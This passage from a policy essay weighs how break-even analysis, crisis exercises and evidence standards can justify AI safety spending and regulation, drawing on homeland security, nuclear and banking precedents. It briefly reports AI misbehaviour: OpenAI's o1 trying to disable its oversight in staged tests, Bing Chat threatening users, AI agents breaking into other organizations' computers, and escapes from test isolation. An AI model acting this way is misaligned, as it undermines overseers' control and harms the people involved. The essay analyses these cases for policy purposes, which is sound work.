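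The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for security rules, including those on border documents, because it had no reliable estimate of the chance of an attack. White House guidance from 2003 recommends a similar calculation when agencies can't quantify an important benefit. The Biden administration updated that guidance in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded the update in January 2025, as Robinson recounts.

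The method works best when people's estimates of the probability differ but all fall on the same side of the threshold. Officials who put the chance of an attack at 4% and 15% a year can both support a measure that breaks even at 2%. If their estimates were 0.1% and 10%, the calculation would show that their disagreement matters but would not resolve it.

A recent shipping rule is a good candidate for the method. The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) set minimum cybersecurity requirements for American ships and port facilities, including training, drills and backups. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the rule in *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025). It reported a cost of about $139 million a year and noted that the Coast Guard could not put a monetary value on the benefits.

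The Coast Guard cited a 2017 cyberattack that cost the shipping company Maersk nearly $300 million. If the Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule would halve such a loss, it would break even if ports suffered nearly one attack of that size every year. But the $300 million leaves out what late cargo and idle trucks cost everyone else. If an attack on American ports cost $10 billion in total and the rule halved that loss, one attack every 36 years would be enough to break even. Officials could then debate whether ports face such an attack that often, which is more useful than debating whether cybersecurity is worth having.

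### Homeland security after September 11

Mueller and Stewart applied break-even analysis to the growth in American homeland security spending after September 11, 2001. They estimated that federal, state and local governments were spending $75 billion a year more than before. They assumed that older security measures and a more vigilant public removed 50% of the risk and that the new spending removed another 45%, which they considered generous. If a successful attack costs $100 million, the new spending breaks even at 75 billion/(100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year.

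The spending would break even at 33 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005, about one a year like September 11, or one nuclear explosion in Manhattan every 30 years.

These figures count attacks that would succeed with no security at all, but what matters is how many would succeed without the new spending. On the paper's own assumptions, the older measures and the public would stop half of those attacks, so the figures should be halved. The new spending breaks even if, without it, about 833 small attacks would succeed each year or one nuclear explosion would occur every 60 years. The correction makes no practical difference for small attacks.

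The calculation also covers only one size of attack at a time, although the spending protects against all of them. If, without any security, there were one London-sized attack a year, one September 11-sized attack every ten years and one nuclear explosion every hundred, the expected annual loss would be $5 billion + $20 billion + $50 billion, or $75 billion. Preventing 45% of that loss would save about $34 billion a year, still less than half of the new spending.

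Two-thirds of that benefit comes from the nuclear bomb. Mueller and Stewart accept that someone who fears such an attack could justify the total on paper, but they say the money should then go toward preventing nuclear terrorism instead of general protection. For an attack that provokes a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, they similarly recommend that governments learn not to overreact. This answer is less convincing, because the officials who buy airport scanners can't control how a future president will respond to an attack.

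Defenders of the spending can reply that security kept attacks rare. Mueller and Stewart answer that security would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for the risk without it to approach the level regulators usually call unacceptable. They doubt that the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed that many people in total, even if all had succeeded. They answer the objection that terrorists might become more destructive by saying that decades of data show no such trend.

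That second answer would be much weaker for AI, which has a short record and changes quickly. But their demand for a comparison of costs and benefits still applies. They cite an estimate that airport delays caused 500 extra road deaths a year by leading travelers to drive instead of fly, so a precaution can itself do harm. They also cite a study estimating that $2 billion for vaccination and nutrition would save more than 1.5 million lives. A government that cut its security budget might not spend the savings on children abroad, so it is often fairer to compare a precaution with what else the same agency could buy.

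### What an exercise is worth

An exercise that can't justify a large program may still be worth its modest cost, because it can reveal something that changes a decision. Suppose an exercise costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a fault. Repairing the fault would cost $5 million and be worth $40 million, a net gain of $35 million. The expected value of the exercise is 0.2 × $35 million, or $7 million, which leaves $5 million after subtracting the cost of the exercise.

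The $40 million already takes into account the probability of an attack. It might be the value of avoiding $4 billion in extra damage from an attack that has a 1% chance of happening before the repaired system wears out. If that chance were 0.1%, the repair would be worth only $4 million. Officials should then leave the fault alone, and finding it would be worth nothing. The exercise breaks even when the repair is worth $15 million, which means a 0.375% chance of attack.

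The calculation also assumes that someone repairs the fault. British officials had completed only 8 of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus by June 2020. At that rate, about 36%, the expected value of the $2 million exercise would fall from $7 million to about $2.5 million. Spending on carrying out the recommendations could therefore be a better use of money than a second exercise.

Officials should compare an exercise with cheaper ways of finding the same fault. Suppose a lawyer and an engineer could review the plan at their desks for $100,000, with a 15% chance of finding the fault. If the exercise would find everything they would, adding it to their review raises the chance only from 15% to 20%. Those five percentage points are worth $1.75 million, less than the exercise costs. The government should pay for the desk review and skip the exercise, unless it expects players to reveal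 something that readers can't, such as how two agencies behave when each thinks the other is in charge.

The U.S. Coast Guard faced a choice of this kind over penetration tests, in which a company hires experts to try to break into its computers. Tests every five years would cost the industry about $11 million a year, and annual tests would cost about $55 million. The agency wrote that the value of these tests for most organizations "cannot be overstated", but it chose the five-year requirement because it considered annual tests prohibitively expensive. It also expected other checks, such as automated scans and yearly audits, to reduce the need for them.

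The choice may well have been right, but the Coast Guard lacked the figures to show it. It could not estimate how much companies would spend on fixing the weaknesses revealed by the tests, or the value of the losses companies would avoid. It also cut the required drills from four a year to two after companies complained that it had underestimated the cost. Four drills are unlikely to be worth twice as much as two, since the later ones will mostly reveal the same weaknesses as the earlier ones.

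### Measures that help in many disasters

Some measures work against several kinds of disaster, so officials can add up the probabilities of those disasters. For example, offline backups for hospitals might cost $50 million a year and prevent $2 billion of a $20 billion loss, whether the cause was a criminal gang, a foreign state, a software fault or AI agents that nobody controlled. The backups would break even if the four causes had a combined probability of 2.5% a year.

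A system for tracking rogue AI agents might cost the same and remove 40% of the loss, but only if AI agents were the cause. It would break even if the probability of a loss from that cause were 0.625%. The tracking system is a better purchase than the backups only if rogue agents account for more than a quarter of the total risk. Officials therefore need a rough idea of how the causes compare, which may be easier to get than a probability for each.

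Maersk's recovery shows how general such protection can be. Its staff restored their data after two weeks with the help of one clean copy in Ghana, which survived because a blackout had disconnected the server before the attack. A company that deliberately kept an offline copy would have the same protection against almost any attacker and many accidents. By contrast, the smallpox vaccinations that followed Dark Winter could protect people against only one threat.

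Trained response staff are also useful in many emergencies. For example, Britain hired staff for a no-deal exit from the European Union and could redeploy them in the pandemic. But the staff need suitable skills, and when a disaster affects every region at once, there is nobody to send from elsewhere.

Incident reporting also provides evidence about probability, which exercises can't supply. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed that operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyberattacks. According to *CISA publishes 447-page draft of cyber incident reporting rule*, the agency expected the rule to cost about $230 million a year, cover more than 316,000 organizations and produce about 210,000 reports over a decade. That is roughly $12,000 per report. If those organizations lost $20 billion a year to cyberattacks, reducing those losses by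 just over 1% would cover the rule's cost, even if no AI catastrophe ever happened. The reports would reduce losses only if the agency analyzed them and warned other organizations in time.

Proposals for AI emergencies include both general and specialized measures. In a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend emergency response plans, closer monitoring, and giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. Limited permissions would also reduce the damage from ordinary software faults and from criminals who hijack an agent, but an agent that must wait for approval gets less done.

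Stix and colleagues argue that society is very likely to face a threat of losing control of AI eventually, but they do not estimate the likelihood of particular disasters. "Eventually" is too vague for setting a yearly budget. An event with a constant 0.01% chance each year is also almost certain to happen eventually, but it could take tens of thousands of years. Their advice on permissions is easier to defend than their forecast because it would also prevent common failures.

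In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), three AI researchers make a broader case for resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want aligning AI systems to be only one of several defenses, and they call resilience the most neglected of them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a society can't rely on every developer to make its models safe or on every government to keep them away from criminals.

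This argument for resilience needs no estimate of when a catastrophe will happen. But officials still need to know what an extra dollar would achieve, because a neglected measure may not be worth funding. Kapoor and colleagues also believe that human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. People who expect a superintelligence to overcome those limits quickly have less reason to value backups and trained staff, which help in many scenarios but probably not in the one that worries them most. They have more reason to spend on preventing superintelligence from being developed or on making it safe.

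Measures that reduce the damage from AI failures may become more valuable as hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. If they are right, the potential loss from a widespread AI failure is growing, whatever its cause. If that loss doubles, a measure that prevents the same share of it for the same cost breaks even at half the probability of failure.

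### When the imagined loss is enormous

Anyone can lower the break-even probability by describing a worse disaster. American regulators value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, so an event that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion. A $200 million measure that removed 10% of that loss would break even if the event had a one in 50,000 chance of happening each year. If the event killed all eight billion people, the break-even probability would fall to one in 40 million. Nobody can show that the real probability is lower than that, so the argument seems to justify almost any expense.

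Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. The mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet looks like a good bet, even if there is only a tiny chance that he is honest.

One reply is that enormous losses can appear on both sides of a decision. Mueller and Stewart quote the security expert Bruce Schneier, who objects that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". A government might slow AI development because a system could escape and kill everyone, or speed it up because a rival could build such a system first. If the imagined loss is the same either way, officials can't use its size to choose between the policies and have to ask how much each would change its probability.

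The calculation also goes wrong if it keeps r at 10% for larger disasters. Backups that would save a tenth of the cost of a blackout might do almost nothing against an AI system that had taken power from governments. If the $200 million measure would remove only 0.1% of the $100 trillion loss, it breaks even at an annual probability of 0.2% instead of 0.002%. Someone who sees a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, or about 0.04% a year, should support the measure if it would remove 10% of the loss and oppose it if it would remove only 0.1%.

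Large possible losses still deserve attention. A 1% chance of millions of deaths is very different from the mugger's promise, and governments routinely spend money on smaller risks. Officials could start by calculating whether a measure would pay for itself by preventing ordinary failures and moderate disasters. If it would, they can fund it without settling the argument about extinction. If it is worth funding only because of the largest imagined loss, they need evidence from outside the scenario that the steps leading to the disaster are possible and that the measure would interrupt one of them. The break-ins of 2026 provide some evidence of this kind for isolating AI tests better.

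Even then, officials should compare the measure with others that address the same disaster. Suppose better isolation would remove 1% of the risk of an AI takeover for $100 million, while hospital backups would remove 0.001% for $200 million. Isolation would remove 2,000 times as much risk per dollar, however large the imagined loss is.

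## Whether exercises can justify regulation

If a government buys hospital backups after a simulated attack and no attack comes, it may have wasted some public money. Forbidding a company to release an AI model imposes losses on other people. The company loses sales, its customers lose a product, and patients may wait longer for a drug the model would have helped to find. None of them agreed to this, and some will think the danger is imaginary. The company can also sue, and officials then have to explain their evidence to a judge.

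Regulation therefore usually needs better evidence than spending does, but this depends on how burdensome the rule is. Requiring a few developers to write a report each year imposes less on people than the $32 billion shelter program that American civil defense officials wanted taxpayers to fund in 1956.

### What counts as evidence

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for the most capable AI models, saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also asked a group of scholars for advice. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), counts observed harm as evidence, as well as comparisons with past cases, modeling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

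Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. They also describe how ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

These examples support some exercises better than others. Physicists could predict a nuclear explosion from a tested theory, and climate modelers had physics and measurements. An exercise in which AI agents take over factories has no comparable theory. The report's examples from AI are staged tests, such as one in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its oversight in 5% of runs. The report gives good reasons to act before anyone is hurt, but little reason to treat a tabletop exercise as evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

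The historical cases also come mostly from disputes in which the warnings proved right, such as those over tobacco and fossil fuels. But scholars once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power to argue for strong precaution, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) says in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that these examples now look "badly out of date".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence makes governments neglect some risks, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what they can measure, and unprecedented harms leave no data. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth.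 Nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at the 95% confidence level, but they helped to persuade engineers that they could delay acting on warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025, and the United States and Britain one each.

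Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". This slightly understates the drawbacks, since reports can leak security secrets and are useless unless a government employs people who understand them. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a government can repeal a reporting rule if the reports reveal nothing of interest.

The two sides are closer than their argument suggests. An earlier article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which Casper and colleagues criticize, calls for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". (Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose.) Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, disagrees with Casper and colleagues more strongly. He would leave existing regulation alone until people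 understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The California report also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but it treats ignorance about that risk as a reason to collect evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of views that AI researchers around the world share, supports this approach and recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers.

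*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. The first edition warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, and the new wording adds that a bad rule can be hard to remove.

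Exercises make the dilemma a little easier because organizers can hold one within months, long before a statistical record exists. But this early evidence is mostly about how to respond to a catastrophe. A minister who learns from an exercise that nobody can order a data center to shut down has good reason to propose a law granting that power, but still does not know whether to restrict the models running there.

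### Whether imagined harms crowd out real ones

Critics object that worst-case stories can support opposite policies. They also worry that officials who spend their time on such stories will neglect people AI is already harming.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that visions of AI's future narrow the range of policies people take seriously. They compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI will wipe out humanity, with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance faster, and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harm to marginalized groups. The comparison shows how advocates argue, but it can't show whether imagined disasters displaced other concerns, because it covers only one text from each camp and doesn't examine lawmakers' decisions.

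Current laws suggest that exercises have not drawn officials' attention away from present harms so far. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that research on present harms informed the EU's AI Act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) want governments to address the danger of extinction, and in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* they complain that existing rules deal instead with matters such as consumer safety and privacy. Exercises could still shift officials' attention, since a day spent responding to a simulated rogue AI is more memorable than a memo on biased hiring software. Some rules avoid the conflict between present harms and catastrophic risks. For example, a system for reporting AI incidents could record both a wrongful arrest and a break-in by an AI agent.

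### From "possible" to "regulate"

The strong form of the precautionary principle seems to justify regulation without an estimated probability of harm, because it requires governments to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this form because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, approving a new drug might kill some patients, but so might banning it. In *Laws of Fear*, he instead defends a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks.

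When officials can't assign probabilities, this narrower kind of precaution can take the form of maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, when the chooser cares little about the extra gains from the riskier option, and when that option could end in something unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner, who applied these conditions to environmental policy, added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein similarly thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause very large losses.

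An exercise can support only part of the case for regulation. It can show that a disaster would be worse than officials had assumed, for example because hospitals could not restore their files. But the organizers take the attack as given, so the exercise is not evidence that the threat is realistic. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence of that threat, at least for the step in which AI agents get into other organizations' computers. Exercises also provide little evidence about the downsides of regulation, because players deal only with the catastrophe and not with the years in which the same technology works well.

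For AI, those costs may be large. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. An essay in Lawfare applies maximin more freely and treats regulation as justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe. That reasoning holds only if the regulation could not lead to something equally bad. A country that halts its AI research might let a less careful rival take the lead, or might face an epidemic without a vaccine that AI would have helped to design. If regulating and not regulating could both end in millions of deaths, maximin gives officials no clear reason to prefer either.

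Exercises could be more useful here if organizers had one group respond to a crisis under existing law and another respond to the consequences of a halt. In the Intelligence Rising games, the side that had fallen behind sometimes attacked the leader. A similar result after a halt would help officials decide which reactions to plan for, though it would not show that a real war was likely.

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, by the legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), favors a less absolute method that weighs the worst outcome against the best. If α is the weight on the worst outcome, the value of an option is α × worst + (1 − α) × best. Suppose that allowing a type of AI system could gain $2 trillion or lose $10 trillion, while halting it would gain nothing at best and lose $1 trillion at worst. Allowing it is then worth 2 − 12α and halting it −α, in trillions of dollars.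 By this method, regulators should halt it if α is above 2/11, or about 0.18.

Suppose a new scenario raises the worst loss from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. The threshold drops to about 0.02, so even a very optimistic regulator should order the halt. Farber likes the method partly because elected officials can understand it and choose α openly. But the person who writes the worst case can affect the answer as much as the official who chooses α, so Farber would have officials ask whether each extreme outcome is plausible enough to consider.

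Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the precautionary principle and the right to life, and they say experts generally agree the risk is not zero. But nearly every conceivable disaster has some chance of happening, so "not zero" is too low a bar for a legal duty. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires.

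### What courts ask for

American courts seldom demand evidence from a legislature. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Under that standard, lawmakers could base a licensing law on an exercise alone. Laws that compel companies to publish information can face a stricter test because they affect free speech. In a 2018 case about notices in pregnancy clinics, the Court said that a required disclosure must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical".

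Government agencies have to meet a higher standard than legislatures. Judges can strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency does not explain how the facts led to it. Some statutes require more. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned a limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the workplace safety agency had not first found that existing exposures posed a significant risk. The leading opinion added that the agency did not need anything close to scientific certainty to make that finding.

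Courts allow agencies to rely on predictions. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in gasoline without requiring proof that lead from cars had already harmed anyone. In 1983 the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In both cases, though, the agencies relied on scientific studies and expert analysis, not on crisis exercises.

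Exercises have had legal weight as evidence about plans. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not exclude the results of emergency exercises from its licensing hearings, because those results mattered to the decision. Four years later a licensing board found that an exercise had exposed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The exercise did not have to show how likely a meltdown was to be good evidence of gaps in the plan.

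White House guidance from 2003, which came back into force in 2025, lets agencies present a range of plausible scenarios when they can't estimate probabilities. It gives no method for constructing the scenarios and little help in using them, as Farber complains. An agency could take a scenario from an exercise, but it would have to explain in court why it chose that one over a milder one.

European Union law accepts precaution more readily. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not fully established the danger to people. But the court required a thorough scientific assessment and ruled out measures based on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". In 2018 the same court annulled restrictions on the insecticide fipronil, mainly because the European Commission had not assessed the consequences of imposing them. Under this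 standard, staged tests and documented break-ins would probably support a regulation better than a tabletop exercise would. None of these American or European cases treats a role-played crisis as evidence that the crisis is likely.

### Laws that require an exercise

Governments can also avoid the question of likelihood by requiring the exercise itself. Since 2010 American law has required the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to test whether large banks could survive an imagined recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. The Federal Reserve gives no probability for such a recession, but it uses the results to decide how much capital each bank must keep to absorb losses.

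Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-adjusted assets, and its capital falls from 12% of that amount to 8% in the scenario. Leaving aside its dividends, the bank has to keep a buffer of 4%, or $20 billion, on top of the ordinary minimum. If a milder scenario reduced its capital by only three percentage points, the buffer would be $15 billion. The designers' choice of recession therefore changes this one bank's required buffer by $5 billion. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Federal Reserve should let the public comment on its models and scenarios. The Federal Reserve proposed to do so in October 2025.

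The precedent of bank stress tests shows that a law can impose real costs on the basis of an imagined event. It is weaker support for doing the same with AI, because bank regulators have records of many recessions and millions of loans, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. Even with those records, passing a test can be poor evidence that a bank is safe. Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

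Emergency exercises at nuclear plants more closely resemble the ones that AI policymakers hold. After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators began requiring plants to rehearse emergencies with state and local authorities, now every two years. Since 2005 the law has also required a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years. These exercises cost little compared with a reactor, and their purpose is to find gaps in plans, which exercises do well. They can become too familiar, so in 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told plants to vary their scenarios so that staff would not know what to expect.

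A similar rule for AI could require a developer to show officials, at short notice, that it can identify which of its agents are behaving dangerously, shut them down and warn the organizations they have broken into. To justify the rule, the government would need evidence that such an emergency was possible and that developers might not be ready, but not that the emergency was likely. The 2026 break-ins provide some evidence of both. Anthropic, for example, missed an incident from January in one of its searches of its own records.

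### How much evidence each measure needs

The evidence a government needs to justify a measure depends on how much harm the measure would do if the danger turned out to be small, and on how easily the government could reverse it. The table lists five measures in order of how much evidence they need, from least to most.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | What exercises can add |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The harm is a realistic possibility, and outsiders lack information about it | Which facts officials would need in a crisis |
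| Mandatory exercises | An emergency is possible, and a failed response would be costly | Gaps that earlier exercises found |
| Testing | The tests can reveal a dangerous system | Situations worth staging |
| Licensing | The danger is significant, and regulators can tell dangerous systems from safe ones | Very little |
| A halt | The danger is grave, and a halt would not bring one as bad | Possible reactions to a halt |

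Justifying a licensing requirement takes much better evidence than justifying a testing requirement, because a mistaken test result has worse consequences under licensing. Suppose developers submit 100 models a year and two are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would flag about 12 models, of which ten would be safe. Developers would have to investigate ten false alarms if the law required only testing and reporting, but a licensing law would keep those ten safe models off the market. Officials might accept that if the two dangerous models could cause catastrophes, but not if they would cause only minor harm, and officials can't learn which is true from an exercise.

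A halt needs the most evidence because it affects every system, including the safe ones. A three-month pause after a serious incident would need less evidence than an indefinite ban, since developers could resume work once they had found the cause.

Current law in California and the European Union is mostly low on this scale. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, is mainly a reporting law. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Developers largely choose their own tests and do not need a license under the law.

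The EU's AI Act goes further for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must run tests, including adversarial ones, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write scenarios showing how each major risk could arise, so the code makes a kind of enactment part of compliance. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers.

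Neither law requires developers to get a license before training a model or to rehearse a crisis with the government. Leaving out the exercises is hard to justify by a lack of evidence, because the case for requiring them takes little more evidence than the case for requiring reporting.

Starting at the bottom of the scale is risky because, if AI advances quickly, reports may reveal a serious danger too late for a legislature to pass a stricter law. The legislature could reduce the delay by deciding in advance what would trigger the next step. For example, it could require outside testing if a developer reports two escapes from isolated test environments in a year. Exercises could check whether officials would recognize such a trigger, which participants in the European FlowGPT exercises did not have.

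### Who commissions and publishes an exercise

An exercise that leads to regulation gives its designers some influence over other people's rights. A company that wants light regulation could commission a scenario in which voluntary cooperation prevents a catastrophe, and a group that wants a ban could commission one in which only a ban does. Either might get the result it wants without falsifying anything, just by choosing the initiating event and the adjudicator.

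In the workshop paper *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) propose rules for a related problem, the use of simulations in which language models stand in for whole populations, such as the crowd at a large event or a country's immigrants. A government could use a simulated crowd to plan an evacuation, but an attacker could use it to do as much harm as possible. Luo and colleagues ask policymakers not to treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical results, not to simulate people without their participation, and not to use simulations without accountability.

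The accountability that Luo and colleagues demand for simulations applies almost unchanged to exercises with human players. They want a public record of who commissioned a simulation, who chose the scenarios and what the model leaves out. They also want the checks on its validity to be outside the commissioner's control, and a formal way for people affected by a decision to challenge it. The nuclear industry has already faced a conflict of interest in its exercises. In 2004 its trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the attackers for mock raids, although Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of the plants. The 2005 law on mock attacks required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to limit such conflicts.

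Participation matters for practical as well as ethical reasons. A cabinet exercise might assume that hospitals can go back to paper records overnight, and a nurse could point out that half the staff have never used them. Luo and colleagues would involve such people while the scenario is being written, because a review of the finished results comes too late to change what the simulation measures. This is easier for an exercise than for a simulation of millions of people, since the organizers can invite people like the nurse.

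Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result can gain authority once it enters the official record, and later become the baseline for other studies. Exercises carry the same risk, since an official may remember that "the government lost control by day six" and forget that an umpire decided it. Luo and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish reports on how they built and checked a simulation and how people have used it. For an exercise, such a report could list the assumptions, the players' jobs and the rulings on which each finding depends. Organizers could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they should not need to hide who funded the exercise.

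Organizers have often published exercise results late or not at all. Public Health England finished its report on Exercise Cygnus in 2017, but the public saw it only in 2020. AI companies rehearse the political reaction to a catastrophe in private exercises. A company is free to prepare in private, but if it cites such an exercise to Congress in support of a bill, lawmakers should ask for the scenario and the results.

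### Testing a policy inside a scenario

One can use a scenario to test whether a proposed regulation would work, rather than to show that regulation is needed. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose an AI policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in their own interests. Someone who proposes to "win the race" against China, for example, has to explain what the winner would do with its lead before China caught up.

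The group says this changed its own plans. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, it realized that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It then added, earlier in the story, an urgent program to develop that technology. The finding is useful even to readers who don't believe the rest of the story, because engineers can investigate whether the technology exists, just as a lawyer can check whether an exercise was right about a missing legal power.

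The verdict on a whole policy is less reliable because whoever writes the scenario decides which policies pass. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a law that makes developers liable for harm. In its scenario, a company has an AI system that may be dangerous and a Chinese competitor two months behind, and the threat of lawsuits does not change what happens next. In a scenario about criminals misusing a chatbot, the same law might have led the developer to add safeguards. The group concedes this and says that arguing about which scenario is more plausible is part of the purpose.

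An author can also make a bad policy look good by drafting enough scenarios. Suppose a policy would help in only 5% of plausible futures. Someone who drafts 20 scenarios, each drawn independently and at random from those futures, has a 64% chance of finding at least one in which the policy works. An author who deliberately picks a future where it works needs only one draft. The AI Futures Project accordingly treats a successful scenario as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a policy is good. It also warns that writing a detailed story can make the author too confident in it, and recommends policies that would work in many different futures.

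A fairer test would have a policy's supporters write it out in full, its opponents write the scenarios, and a third group reject any scenario that contradicts known facts. Opponents have good reason to look for the weak points that supporters would avoid. If a licensing law failed only in scenarios where regulators never read the applications, its supporters would know to ask for more staff. A national licensing law that failed because developers moved abroad would need an agreement with other countries before it was worth passing.
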